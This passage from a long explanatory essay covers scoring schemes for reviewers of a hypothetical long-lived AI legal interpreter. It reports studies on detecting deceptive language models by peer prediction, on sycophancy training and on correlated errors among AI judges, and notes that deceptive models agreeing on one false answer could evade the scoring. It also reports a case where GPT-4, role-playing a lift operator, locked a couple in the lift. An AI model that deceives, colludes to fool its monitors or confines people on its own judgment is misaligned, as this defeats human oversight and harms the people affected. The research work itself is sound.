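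Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if everyone shares a prior, and that no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher payoff. The expert also has a reason to forecast honestly, because it receives a logarithmic score for its own forecasts.

A second theorem doesn't assume a common prior, but it requires a large and varied group. Suppose reviewers' estimates of the share of unfaithful rulings ranged from 5% to 20%. The theorem's formula then requires more than 12,000 reviewers and as many experts to keep the possible gain from lying below 0.01 points, a quarter of an honest reviewer's score. Smaller groups may work too, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

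When answers are free text, their wording also affects the score. Knowing the source's verdict can add at most 1.8 points to the score for forecasting a flag, but if the source's style makes each of 400 words 1% more probable, that adds 4 points. Qiu and colleagues show the expert both models' answers to three earlier questions to help it learn how each model writes. They also repeated their tests with models from different families and equal numbers of honest and deceptive models, and found similar trends. This suggests that the scores don't depend only on similar wording.

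### Retraining a deceptive model

Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions in 85 domains, including mathematics, medicine and law. They rewrote the multiple-choice questions so that models had to answer in their own words, and used the correct answers only to measure accuracy afterwards.

Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. To restore its accuracy, they collected answers from four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of which was instructed to deceive. The expert that scored these answers was SmolLM-135M, a model about a sixtieth the size of Llama-3.1-8B. They then trained the deceptive model on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer-prediction score.

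This recovered most of the lost accuracy. Training on a judge model's 1-to-10 scores for each answer worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

The result is impressive for such a small expert, but three of the four copies weren't told to deceive, so most questions probably had at least one good answer to learn from. The experiment shows that the score can pick out better answers, but it leaves open whether a group of deceptive models would become honest if scored only against one another.

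### When the judge is much weaker

In another test, Qiu and colleagues told some copies of a model to answer honestly and others to deceive, then checked how well different scores distinguished the two groups. When the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the size of the judge, the judge's marks were worse than random guessing. Peer prediction still worked when the deceptive models were more than 100 times the size of the expert, and it generally worked better as the size gap grew.

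Their explanation is that a capable expert can solve the question itself, so it learns little from the source. A weak expert relies on the source, so a misleading answer harms its forecast more and earns a lower score.

The results for individual questions are less striking. Depending on the models, the honest copy outscored the deceptive one on 44% to 81% of questions, and the best result came from an expert larger than the models it was scoring. Qiu and colleagues also found that peer prediction scores had a correlation of 0.19 with whether an answer was correct when the expert had half a billion parameters, and −0.16 when it had 7 billion. The scores from a 7-billion-parameter judge had a correlation of 0.24, so asking a capable judge directly may be better when one is available.

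The correlation between average peer-prediction scores and accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 across mathematical domains, 0.33 for subjects outside science and mathematics, and 0.02 for the humanities. Qiu and colleagues suggest that models' starting beliefs may differ less in technical subjects.

That is a bad sign for constitutional rulings. The law questions in the collection are also easier to score than real disputes. One is about which jury instruction is correct when a man fires a gun he believed was unloaded. It has an official answer, as exam questions do, but a panel reviewing rulings must also decide what contested words mean.

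The theorems cover only the case where one model deceives and the others stay honest. Qiu and colleagues' first tests of deceptive groups had mixed results. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest answers scored higher when one participant was deceptive, but deceptive answers scored higher when two or three were. With a much smaller expert, each participant still had an overall incentive to be honest even when three were deceptive. But the researchers told the deceptive models only to give convincing false answers. If the models agreed on the same false answer, their answers would be easier to predict, and the deception would be harder to catch.

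All the models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models may be better at coordinating, and the experiments don't test that.

### Using the truth serum against flattery

Language models often change their answers to match what a user seems to believe, which is called sycophancy. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used the Bayesian truth serum to train a model not to do this, without giving it any correct answers.

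Each training prompt contained a true-or-false question and a user's opinion about it. The model answered each prompt 64 times, and each time it also predicted what percentage of people would say "true". Mytsyk and colleagues treated the 64 responses as a panel, scored them with the truth serum, and trained the model to produce more responses like the high-scoring ones.

To see why flattery should score worse than honesty, suppose the model concludes "true" in 80% of its responses on half of all questions and in 20% on the other half. A response's own conclusion is the only evidence it has about which kind of question it is answering. If the other responses are honest, a response that concludes "true" and reports it gets an average information score of +0.13. A response that concludes "false" but reports "true" to please the user averages −0.43, because "true" is usually less common on such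 questions than the group forecasts.

Mytsyk and colleagues prove that, in a large enough group, honest answers score higher on average than flattering ones, even if some of the group are flattering the user. As with Prelec's original method, the group can't raise its information score by agreeing on a rule for answering, though reversing every answer scores as well as answering honestly. A unanimous group that forecasts its own answers perfectly scores zero, so training neither rewards nor discourages those answers, and the model can get stuck there.

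The main test used SmolLM3-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters. The user's opinion changed the model's answers on 23% of the test questions before training and 4% afterwards. The model's accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%.

The method worked less well on the four other models. Three showed no significant change on the same test. The fourth, Phi-3, eventually gave the same answer whether or not the user expressed an opinion, but only because it had started giving one answer to every question. Mytsyk and colleagues had to use the correct answers to choose an earlier version without this problem. Training SmolLM3 on examples with known answers reduced the share of answers it changed to 1% and used about an eightieth as much computing as the method.

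Some of the results don't fit the theory. Rewarding only the forecasts reduced sycophancy almost as much as the full truth serum, though the forecast score doesn't depend on the response's own answer. Witkowski and Parkes's version, which has a stronger guarantee for small groups, didn't significantly reduce sycophancy. Mytsyk and colleagues suspect that the reductions come from rewarding rarer answers more, but they ran each experiment only once and can't rule out other explanations.

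They also warn that their results "say nothing about correctness". All 64 responses come from one model, so they can show what it believes when nobody is pressing it, but they also reflect its misconceptions. The method might stop an AI reviewer from deferring to a confident AI interpreter, but if the reviewer has misunderstood the two-thirds rule, it would learn to defend its mistake.

### How many judges is a panel worth?

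Using several different models seems an obvious way to avoid this problem, but it helps only if they make different mistakes. A formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish gives a rough measure of how far they do. The payer takes questions with known answers and records a 1 whenever a judge is wrong and a 0 whenever it is right. He then calculates the correlation between these records for each pair of judges. If k judges have an average correlation of r, the effective number of judges is

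k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Nine judges count as nine independent judges if r is zero, and as one if r is 1, which means they always make the same mistakes. Nine careful reviewers on the original panel would count as 8.4, because unfaithful rulings are slightly harder for all of them.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine language models from seven developers. They judged whether a short passage supports a statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. This is a little like asking whether a founding text supports a ruling, though the passages are far shorter. For each of 1,000 items, Kohli used the majority opinion of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so their effective number was

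9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

All nine models were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1%. If their errors had been independent, we would expect this on fewer than one item. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. A majority of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine models gave the same answer, they were wrong 9% of the time.

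Adding more models of the same kind would barely help, because the effective number can't exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Choosing only the best model from each developer lowered the effective number to 1.93. Asking the models to reason step by step also lowered it, to 1.94.

Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings, since Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. But the effective number was only 2.67 even on items where at least 80% of people gave the same answer. Simulated panels of ten people had effective numbers of 4.0 to 5.8 on three datasets. That comparison favours people somewhat, because people also supplied the answers counted as correct.

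### Better judges can be more alike

Kohli's panel included several older models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer ones on choosing the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right about 92% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to only 1.41 independent judges. Ten weaker judges, made from five openly available models with two prompts each, had an error correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges.

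Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this correlation. If three independent judges were each wrong 5% of the time and 4% of the official answers were wrong, the judges would appear 91% accurate, with a correlation of 0.40 between their errors. But the same three models had a correlation of 0.60 on another dataset, where they were only 71% accurate. Answer-key mistakes could fully explain that result only if about a quarter of the official answers were wrong.

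Mixing strong and weak models made their errors more independent. A group of six strong and five weak judges had an effective number of 3.83, but its majority vote was right less often than that of the three strong models (91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3%). Hossain and colleagues stress that the effective number doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be. A payer who cares only about the verdict may do better with three similar strong models than with a more varied group.

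Even a different kind of model may make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares two "decision models" with three ordinary language models on 5,003 judgments of whether, or how well, a text met a criterion. The decision models give a probability for each permitted answer but write no explanation.

In 84 cases, one decision model, Jev, was especially confident in a rating that differed from the human one. The language models gave the same rating as Jev 96% of the time in these cases, compared with about 50% expected if errors were independent. For the other decision model, agreement was 86.5%, compared with an expected 48%. Combining the judges' verdicts never significantly improved on the most accurate single judge.

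Human raters had also disagreed about most of the cases that Jev got wrong, so not all of these were clear mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the raters followed conventions missing from the written criteria, but haven't tested this. If they are right, a panel that keeps misjudging rulings may need better instructions more than different reviewers.

### What shared errors do to pay and estimates

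Suppose all the AI reviewers on the panel reach the same conclusion, right or wrong, on 39% of rulings, and their errors are independent on the rest. Each still catches 80% of unfaithful rulings and wrongly flags 10% of faithful ones. Nine such reviewers would have an effective number of about 2.2, close to Kohli's figure.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Dasgupta and Ghosh's score | 0.088 | 0.164 |
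| Mutual-information score | 0.040 | 0.133 |
| Chance that a ruling with two flags from two reviewers is unfaithful | 88% | 63% |
| Chance that a ruling with three flags from three reviewers is unfaithful | 98% | 64% |
| Dawid-Skene estimate of that last chance | 98% | 99.8% |

The reviewers' scores have risen sharply, though none of them has become more accurate. A reviewer with the same error rates, but whose mistakes were independent of everyone else's, would still average only 0.088 on Dasgupta and Ghosh's score. If the payer dropped the lowest scorer, he would lose the most informative reviewer.

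The Dawid-Skene model makes a similar mistake. It fits the three reviewers' reports perfectly by estimating that each catches 91% of unfaithful rulings and wrongly flags only 6% of faithful ones. When all three flag a ruling, the model gives a probability of almost 1 that the ruling is unfaithful, but more than a third of such rulings are faithful. This problem is milder than the one with the three copied reviewers, but it would be harder to notice because these reviewers sometimes disagree.

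In Kohli's main test, Dawid-Skene was right 70.7% of the time, slightly less often than a majority vote. On another dataset, it did slightly better (89.5% compared with 88.7%). Weighting the models by their known accuracy made almost no difference on any dataset.

When a payer compares two AI interpreters, shared errors also make the evidence look stronger than it is. If ten reviewers each judge the same 100 rulings, he has 1,000 reports but only 100 separate cases. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, the difference between two sets of answers looked statistically significant in a test that treated every vote as independent, but not in one that counted each case once.

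A high effective number can also be misleading. Hossain and colleagues altered an answer key so that judges who tended to favour an answer because of its position were wrong together more often. As they altered more answers, the apparent effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0. But when at least three-quarters of the judges agreed, their accuracy fell from 90% with 5% of the answers altered to 79% with 20% altered. A smaller group of judges kept failing together, which could not be seen from the average correlation.

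The payer can't find such a group or calculate an effective number without correct answers for at least a sample of rulings.

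## How much does occasional checking help?

A payer who obtains correct answers for a small sample of rulings can also use them to pay reviewers. Suppose he announces that he will check one ruling in ten, chosen at random after the reports are in, and score only those. Under a proper scoring rule, every expected payment shrinks to a tenth, so the honest forecast still has the highest expected payment. Lehmann gives the example of ten published studies, where a payer can elicit honest beliefs about whether they would replicate as long as there is a chance that somebody will repeat at least one of them.

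Rarer checks require higher stakes. When every ruling has an answer key, paying about $180 per point is enough to make up for $5 of reading. When only one ruling in ten is checked, the payer must offer about $1,800 per point. Average pay stays the same, but a careful reviewer who misses the fault in a checked ruling now loses about $1,700 at once. The guarantee assumes that she cares only about her average pay, which becomes harder to believe as the penalties grow.

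With occasional checking, the payer no longer has to worry about what a reviewer's colleagues do. If the rest of the panel passes everything unread, a reviewer who reads still earns more than they do.

### Planting violations

Offering reviewers a bonus whenever a checked report is right discourages careful reading if the payer checks ordinary rulings. Reviewers on the panel can only flag or pass, and passing everything is right 90% of the time, while careful reading is right only 89% of the time. Even a reviewer who has found a fault would earn more on average by passing the ruling, since it is only 47% likely to be unfaithful.

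Suppose instead that half of the checked rulings are violations the payer wrote and slipped into the pile, and the other half are rulings he knows to be faithful. A reviewer who passes everything is now right only 50% of the time. A careful reviewer who catches 80% of the planted violations and passes 90% of the faithful rulings is right 85% of the time. If she finds a fault in a ruling that counts towards her pay, there is an 89% chance that it is a planted violation, so she should flag it.

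How often must he check? A thorough review probably takes more than the $5 worth of time assumed so far. If it takes $50 worth, and a correct report on a checked ruling earns $1,000, reading pays when the probability of a check, p, satisfies

p × $1,000 × (0.85 − 0.50) ≥ $50.

He must therefore check at least one report in seven. The rate would be the same for $5 of effort and a $100 bonus, and doubling the bonus would halve it. At one in seven, 140 rulings contain ten planted violations.

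He could create the same incentive with ordinary rulings by paying $5,000 for a correct flag and about $556 for a correct pass. Careful reviewers would again average $850 per check, and those who always give the same answer would average $500. Liu and Chen (2018) prove in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* that dividing the reward by how common the correct answer is makes honesty strictly best, provided that a reviewer's finding is real evidence for the answer it supports. But the payer has to know the base rate and find a trusted answer for every check, and nine in ten checks will be of faithful rulings.

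Planting violations also lets the payer stop reviewers from relying on easy clues. Suppose, as before, that half of unfaithful rulings lack a quotation from the founding text, compared with 13% of faithful ones. If the planted violations follow the same pattern, a reviewer who looks only for quotations is right on 68% of checks, and the payer must check 30% of reports to make careful reading worthwhile. If the planted violations include quotations as often as faithful rulings do, that reviewer's accuracy drops to 50%, and checking one report in seven is enough again.

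All of this works only if reviewers cannot recognise the planted cases. If the fakes are clumsier than real rulings, a reviewer can read only the rulings that look suspicious and pass the rest unread. Planted cases also test only for faults the payer has thought of. A payer who believed the mistaken commentary on the two-thirds rule would plant correct rulings as violations and punish reviewers who passed them.

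### Does adding peer prediction save checks?

When checks are too expensive to use on every report, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) recommend a flat payment for each unchecked report. They argue in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that scoring those reports by peer prediction makes things worse.

The main example is students who grade one another's essays while teaching assistants mark a few. In the model, a grader can make an effort to learn something about an essay's quality, or can notice a feature such as its length without effort. This feature is unrelated to quality, but all graders see it identically. The teaching assistants' marks contain errors but no bias.

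Gao and colleagues first prove that the problem with quotation-checking is general. A payer who doesn't know how the graders' signals are distributed can't tell which signal he is eliciting. If a feature that takes no effort to observe has the same statistical pattern as the careful judgments, graders who report it earn the same reward as those who judge carefully, whatever payment rule he uses.

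They then compare how many checks each scheme needs. On the panel, suppose the payer scores unchecked rulings with Dasgupta and Ghosh's comparison, at $567 per point, which is just enough to cover $50 of reading. If all the reviewers only check for quotations, as in the earlier example, each earns $160 per unchecked ruling, while one who reads carefully instead averages nothing. The checks must now make up for the lost $160 as well as her effort:

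p × $350 ≥ $50 + (1 − p) × $160.

This requires checking 41% of reports, compared with 14% under the flat payment. He would have to check 35% even to make honest reviewing pay the whole panel better than flagging quotations.

The general theorem assumes that if there were no checks and effort were no burden, there would be an equilibrium based on the free feature that is better for the graders than the truthful one. Under this condition, peer prediction with checks needs at least as many checks to make truth the best equilibrium for everyone as the flat scheme needs to make honesty each grader's best strategy whatever the others do. The flat scheme therefore gives a stronger guarantee with no more checks.

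Gao and colleagues show that the condition holds for all the payments of this type that they know of, including Dasgupta and Ghosh's and Witkowski and Parkes's. Their proof assumes that the free feature is spread evenly over the possible answers and, for payments that use forecasts, that the scoring rule is symmetric. On the panel, the feature doesn't have to be evenly spread. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment, any feature that everyone sees in 5% to 95% of rulings pays better than careful reading.

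The condition can fail if reviewers have no such feature to coordinate on, or if the payment removes the reward for using it. Kong and Schoenebeck designed their later method, which collects a skimmer's verdict as well as the reviewer's own, to remove that reward for features the payer can anticipate. The theorem also assumes that reviewers treat every item alike, that the payer cares only about the number of checks (as when the reward is a grade or a badge), and that the payer chooses what to check before seeing the reports. Gao and colleagues suggest that choosing after seeing the reports might catch uninformative behaviour more efficiently.

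Peer prediction also faces a demanding test here, since it has to make honesty better than every alternative the group might settle on. If the reviewers are already honest, peer prediction can keep them honest without checks, while the flat scheme still needs a check rate of one in seven. The choice therefore depends on how likely the reviewers are to coordinate on an easy alternative. The flat scheme looks safer for a standing panel that sees its scores.

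Peer prediction can reduce the number of checks needed if reviewers are treated differently. Gao and colleagues describe a design by Luca de Alfaro and colleagues in which graders form a tree. Teaching assistants check only the top layer, and the payer compares everyone else with a grader in the layer above. If the checks keep the top layer honest, the next layer does best by being honest too, and so on down the tree. With layers of one, three and nine reviewers, checking only the one at the top would be enough to motivate the whole panel of 13, but each reviewer would have to know which layer she is in.

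There is little practical evidence on either approach. Gao and colleagues say that their system, which gave a constant reward for unchecked grades, worked well over three years in a large class. According to Lehmann, Mandal and colleagues tried to test a mixture of proper scoring and Correlated Agreement on forecasts, but participants in every group did worse than random guessing, so the experiment shows little about the payments.

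### Correcting for an unreliable answer

Trusted answers can be wrong too. If the payer's expert makes independent mistakes on one in ten checked rulings, equally often for faithful and unfaithful ones, the gap between careful reviewers and those who pass everything shrinks from 35 percentage points to 28. The payer then has to check 18% of reports instead of 14%.

If he knows how often the reference answer is wrong, he can correct the score itself. Liu, Wang and Chen (2020), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, borrow a method for training machine-learning models on mislabelled data. Let e₁ be the probability that the reference passes an unfaithful ruling, and e₀ the probability that it flags a faithful one. If a forecast would score S₁ on an unfaithful ruling and S₀ on a faithful one, the payer uses these scores instead:

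- if the reference flags: [(1 − e₀)S₁ − e₁S₀] / (1 − e₁ − e₀)
- if the reference passes: [(1 − e₁)S₀ − e₀S₁] / (1 − e₁ − e₀)

Suppose the reference is a careful peer, so e₁ is 0.2 and e₀ is 0.1. The table compares the ordinary quadratic penalties with the corrected ones. A reviewer forecasts 47% if she has found a fault and 2% if she hasn't.

| Forecast | Ruling unfaithful | Ruling faithful | Corrected, peer flags | Corrected, peer passes |
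|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47% | 0.280 | 0.221 | 0.297 | 0.213 |
| 2% | 0.952 | 0.001 | 1.224 | −0.135 |

If the ruling is faithful, a reviewer who forecasts 2% has a 10% chance of an undeserved penalty of 1.224 and a 90% chance of a small reward of 0.135. Her average penalty is 0.001, the same as if she were scored against a perfect answer key. The average also matches the perfect-key score for the other forecast and for unfaithful rulings. She should therefore report her real belief, even though the payer scores her against someone who makes mistakes.

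The correction makes payments more erratic because it divides the difference between the two possible scores by 1 − e₁ − e₀. The difference becomes 1.4 times as large with a careful peer and five times as large with one who catches only 30% of violations.

Liu and colleagues can estimate the error rates without any checks. They need the share of rulings that one randomly chosen peer flags, the share that two both flag, and the share that three all flag. On the panel, these are 17%, 7.3% and 5.21%. Call them α, β and γ. The hit rate and the false-alarm rate then add up to

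(γ − αβ) / (β − α²) = 0.90

and multiply to

(αγ − β²) / (β − α²) = 0.08.

Only 0.8 and 0.1 fit. To decide which is the hit rate, the payer needs to know only whether most rulings are faithful. If every reviewer gives the same report on every ruling, the payer in Liu and Chen's mechanism treats the reference as uninformative and pays nothing.

But if every reviewer flags the rulings that lack quotations, the formulas rate all the reviewers as flawless, just as the Dawid-Skene model did with the three copied reviewers. Liu and colleagues exclude this case by assuming conditional independence. They say that if reviewers have "side information" to coordinate on, no payment can elicit truthful forecasts unless the correct answers are available.

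A few checks would expose this. The payer could measure the reviewers' error rates on planted violations and on rulings known to be faithful, then apply the correction to everything else. With 100 planted violations, he could estimate a hit rate of 80% to within about 8 percentage points. If quotations had nothing to do with faithfulness, the quotation-checkers would flag 17% of both kinds of ruling, so he would know their reports were worthless as a reference. He would still need the reviewer's errors to be independent of the reference's, because two reviewers who shared a mistake would keep rewarding each other for it.

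Liu and colleagues tested their method on 14 existing datasets, estimating error rates from the reports alone. Seven datasets came from geopolitical and economic forecasting tournaments, and seven from MIT questions on subjects such as state capitals and art prices. Participants' corrected scores had a correlation above 0.8 with their true scores on nine datasets, under both the quadratic and the logarithmic rule. Scoring forecasts against an adjusted average of everyone's forecasts produced correlations above 0.8 on at most six datasets, the determinant payment on at most two, and Correlated Agreement on none. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the last two methods weren't designed to measure accuracy.

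In the tournaments, the majority was right on 86% to 96% of questions, which should make peers' answers good substitutes for the truth. On the MIT questions, it was right on 58% to 76%. The tests show how well the score measures accuracy, but not how people would behave if the score determined their pay.

### Predicting a skilled group

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method for questions that even the payer's experts can't settle, such as how many lives a policy would save. The payer divides forecasters with strong records into two groups. Each forecaster earns more the closer her forecast is to the other group's median.

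Karger and colleagues recognise that this still pays people for agreeing. In their example, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize if all their answers match. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work, and none would gain by being the only one to change. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious work, and that anyone who does it reaches the same answer, the only equilibrium is for everyone to do it. One reliable person is enough here because everyone loses the prize if a single answer differs.

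Large teams reduce the temptation to hide private information. If each member of a 50-person team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that nobody on the team finds it is only 0.5%. A member of the other team who has read the article should therefore use it.

In the experiment mentioned earlier with 1,284 online participants, people paid to predict superforecasters' forecasts were about as accurate as those scored on real outcomes. Lehmann notes that they also spent as long on the questions and consulted as many sources.

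Lehmann objects that this wasn't really a test of reciprocal scoring, because the participants predicted a separate, more skilled group rather than each other. The result is therefore good evidence for using skilled people as a stand-in for the truth, but weak evidence that two equally skilled groups would keep each other accurate. He adds that skilled forecasters might be better at colluding.

In a second study, two teams of superforecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 American policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. The teams' medians were fairly similar, and Karger and colleagues argue that the resulting policy recommendations hold up in hindsight. But nobody can observe how many people would have died under the policies not adopted, so Lehmann treats the study only as a demonstration of the method. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a later paper by Karger,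 Atanasov and Tetlock, suggests using reciprocal scoring for long-range scenarios and for judging how insightful an explanation is.

If the payer can find a small group of experts on the founding text whom both he and the reviewers trust, the reviewers on the panel could predict those experts' verdicts. The experts could judge a random sample of rulings after the reviewers had reported, as another kind of spot check. But a reviewer who knew that the experts had all learned the two-thirds rule from the mistaken commentary would still earn more by predicting their mistake than by correcting it.

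## Could these methods score the reviewers of an AI legal interpreter?

The idea of an AI system that applies a fixed text for a very long time comes from work on long-lived institutions. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of goals and run an institution that follows them for millions of years. They don't claim that anyone should do this or probably will. The institution could store an AI judge along with the goals and consult a fresh copy of it whenever it was unclear what a phrase such as "preserving democracy" required.

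Written rules leave such a judge a lot of room for interpretation. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a conversation in which GPT-4 played a lift operator bound by Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm. When a couple asked for the lobby during a virus lockdown, the model locked them in the lift. It later released them, reasoning that keeping them there might do more harm than good.

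He and colleagues also asked five openly available models whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. For 20 of the rules, the five models failed to agree on more than half of the conversations. For two rules, including one that responses must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", they failed to agree on more than 85%. The study compared the models with each other and not with people, so it shows how much the rules leave open to interpretation, but not which model interpreted them correctly.

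Legal scholars have considered replacing judgment with prediction. In *Cyber Adjudication*, Abramowicz (2003) imagined an online market that would decide lawsuits without a court. Traders would have to put a value on each claim and trade at that value, and the closing values would determine who was liable. He called this a thought experiment and said it was almost certainly too radical to adopt soon. His *Predictive Decisionmaking* discusses systems in which officials or private parties predict later legal decisions instead of judging for themselves. Kleros already pays jurors to predict a majority. But nobody seems to have published a plan for scoring the reviewers of an AI interpreter by peer prediction, so what follows is a design exercise.

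### Do the assumptions hold?

Multi-task payments require many rulings that look alike before anyone reads them. A constitution may cover elections, property and free speech, and some articles will attract more objections than others. Suppose reviewers expect more objections on half of the articles and, without reading the rulings, flag 30% of those on these articles and 4% of the rest. They would average 0.034 points per ruling, more than a third of what careful reviewers earn. If the payer compares each ruling only with others on the same article, their average falls to zero. He can still add up the results across articles, so he doesn't need a long record on each one, but he can't score rulings on an article that comes up once in a generation.

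The assumption that reviewers don't care about the outcome is much less plausible. At $57 per point, the rate that just covers $5 worth of reading, a reviewer who hides a fault she has found gives up about $30. Many people would pay more than that to see their side win a constitutional case, and UMA's voters often had far more at stake. AI reviewers may also have leanings from their training. The payer can weaken the motive to sway the outcome by letting a flag trigger only a further review, so that no reviewer decides a case directly.

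Separate examination is easier to arrange, particularly for AI reviewers, which the payer can run without contact with each other. But the reviewers would all read the same opinion by the interpreter. The law professor Eugene Volokh has proposed judging AI judges by how persuasive experts find their opinions. Hasday (2025), in *Accuracy and the Robot Judge*, objects that an opinion can be persuasive and wrong. Such an opinion could mislead every reviewer in the same way, even if they never communicate. The payer should therefore give some reviewers only the dispute and the founding text, and ask them how they would decide.

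Reviewers must also make different mistakes. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that an institution could remove random changes in its AI systems' values by taking a majority vote among many systems with slightly different backgrounds. If each of nine systems has an independent 10% chance of going wrong, the chance that at least five go wrong is less than 0.1%. The vote doesn't help if all the systems learned the same mistake. Kohli found that nine real models were worth only about two independent judges.

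The worst choice of reviewer would be a copy of the interpreter, which would tend to misread the text in the same places. A panel of such copies would pass nearly everything and average close to zero points. But careful reviewers would also score close to zero if the interpreter almost never made a mistake, because they would have little to flag. We therefore can't tell from the scores alone whether the reviewers are missing mistakes or the interpreter is making almost none.

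Finally, some of the methods assume a common prior, and reviewers' beliefs about the interpreter are unlikely to stay the same for centuries. Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment can cope with gradual change because the payer never has to estimate those beliefs. The Bayesian truth serum is more vulnerable because it needs reviewers who start from similar beliefs. This conflicts with the best protection against shared mistakes, which is to choose reviewers who start from different beliefs.

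### When past rulings become the textbook

A permanent interpreter creates a further problem, because later reviewers will learn what the founding text means partly from the interpreter's rulings. Caragiannis and Schwartzbach's simulated jurors similarly used past verdicts to decide whether to trust their own opinions. Learning from precedent normally helps by making the law more predictable, but reviewers who do so may stop noticing where precedent and the text differ.

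This can happen without any AI. Baseball's rules define the strike zone as a three-dimensional space above home plate, and a pitch is a strike if any part of the ball passes through it. Hasday explains that umpires usually call a pitch a "ball" if it only clips the bottom of the zone's front or the top of its back. The pitch is arguably a strike under the written rule, but the umpires' call is closer to what players and fans expect. Reviewers who had learned the game by watching it would flag an umpire who called such pitches strikes.

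These invented numbers illustrate how agreement can rise while fidelity falls. At first, reviewers judge every ruling by reading the founding text. As before, 10% of rulings are unfaithful, and a reviewer flags 80% of those and 10% of the rest. As rulings accumulate on an article, reviewers begin to check new ones against precedent instead. One ruling in ten departs from precedent, and because this check is easier, a reviewer flags 95% of those and only 2% of the rest.

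On one article in five, however, the precedent rests on an early misreading subtle enough that most reviewers missed it. A ruling on such an article is faithful only if it departs from precedent.

| Articles on which reviewers follow precedent | None | Half | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often two reviewers agree | 81% | 88% | 96% |
| Average multi-task score | 0.088 | 0.122 | 0.156 |
| Dawid-Skene estimate of unfaithful rulings | 10% | 10% | 10% |
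| Dawid-Skene estimate of the share a reviewer flags | 80% | 87% | 95% |
| Actual unfaithful rulings | 10% | 18% | 26% |
| Actual share of them that a reviewer flags | 80% | 44% | 31% |

The share of unfaithful rulings has more than doubled, and the reviewers now miss most of them, despite being neither lazy nor dishonest. But the payer sees only the first four rows, which suggest that his reviewers are getting better while the interpreter stays the same.

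Learning from past rulings doesn't always do harm. If the payer strikes down every ruling that at least two of three careful reviewers flag, only about 1.2% of the remaining rulings are unfaithful, compared with 10% of those the interpreter issued. Reviewers who learned from that record would have a better guide than the interpreter's unfiltered rulings. The danger comes from faults that most reviewers miss at the start. Hasday considers a similar worry about automated umpires, that a programming mistake affects every game, while a human umpire who misjudges the strike zone spoils only his own.

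Rewriting the rules to make them clearer carries a similar risk. He and colleagues had a model rewrite ambiguous rules until 12 simulated readers, each using a different method of interpretation, mostly agreed on how to apply them. One rule required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The new version says only that responses must not promote or condone them. Disagreement fell from 0.265 to 0.027, on a measure where zero means all readers agree. Most of the seven people who compared the old and new rules saw no substantial change in meaning. But a response that never mentions torture satisfies the new rule and arguably breaks the old one. He and colleagues acknowledge that greater consistency doesn't guarantee that a rule still does what its author intended.

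### A combined scheme

Since each method misses something, the most defensible scheme would combine several:

| Part | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Panels with different training | Mistakes that only some panels have learned | Mistakes that every panel has learned |
| Written reasons | Flags that match by coincidence or rest on an easy clue | Shared mistakes, and reasons made up afterwards |
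| Multi-task scores within each article | Reviewers who guess or pass everything | Coordination on an easy clue, and shared mistakes |
| Forecasts of another panel's flags | Reviewers who haven't read the ruling, and disputes nobody expected | Which panel is right |
| Planted cases with sealed answers | Departures from the answers given when the text was adopted | Questions that the adopters didn't foresee or couldn't agree on |

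The most useful panel would never have seen the interpreter's rulings. Its members could be AI systems whose training ended when the founding text was adopted, and which the payer resets after every case. *AGI and Lock-in* lists such resets among the ways an institution could stop its AI systems' values from drifting, but warns that they could raise serious ethical problems if those systems' interests matter morally. In the last column of the illustration, this founding panel and a panel that follows precedent would disagree on about 80% of rulings on the misread articles and only 13% of the others, so the payer could see which articles to check.

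A founding panel keeps any mistakes it started with, so it wouldn't help if its members had all learned the two-thirds rule from the mistaken commentary. It also needs a summary of new technologies and institutions before it can judge disputes about them, and whoever writes the summary can influence the answer. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests giving several copies the evidence and arguments in different orders. If their answers depend on the order, the payer knows the case needs more attention.

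A second panel could use models from several developers, and a third could consist of people. The payer could also tell one panel to read the text narrowly and another to read it in light of its purpose. He and colleagues found that giving five models the same method of interpretation usually reduced their disagreement. Giving panels different methods should increase disagreement and show which rulings depend on the method.

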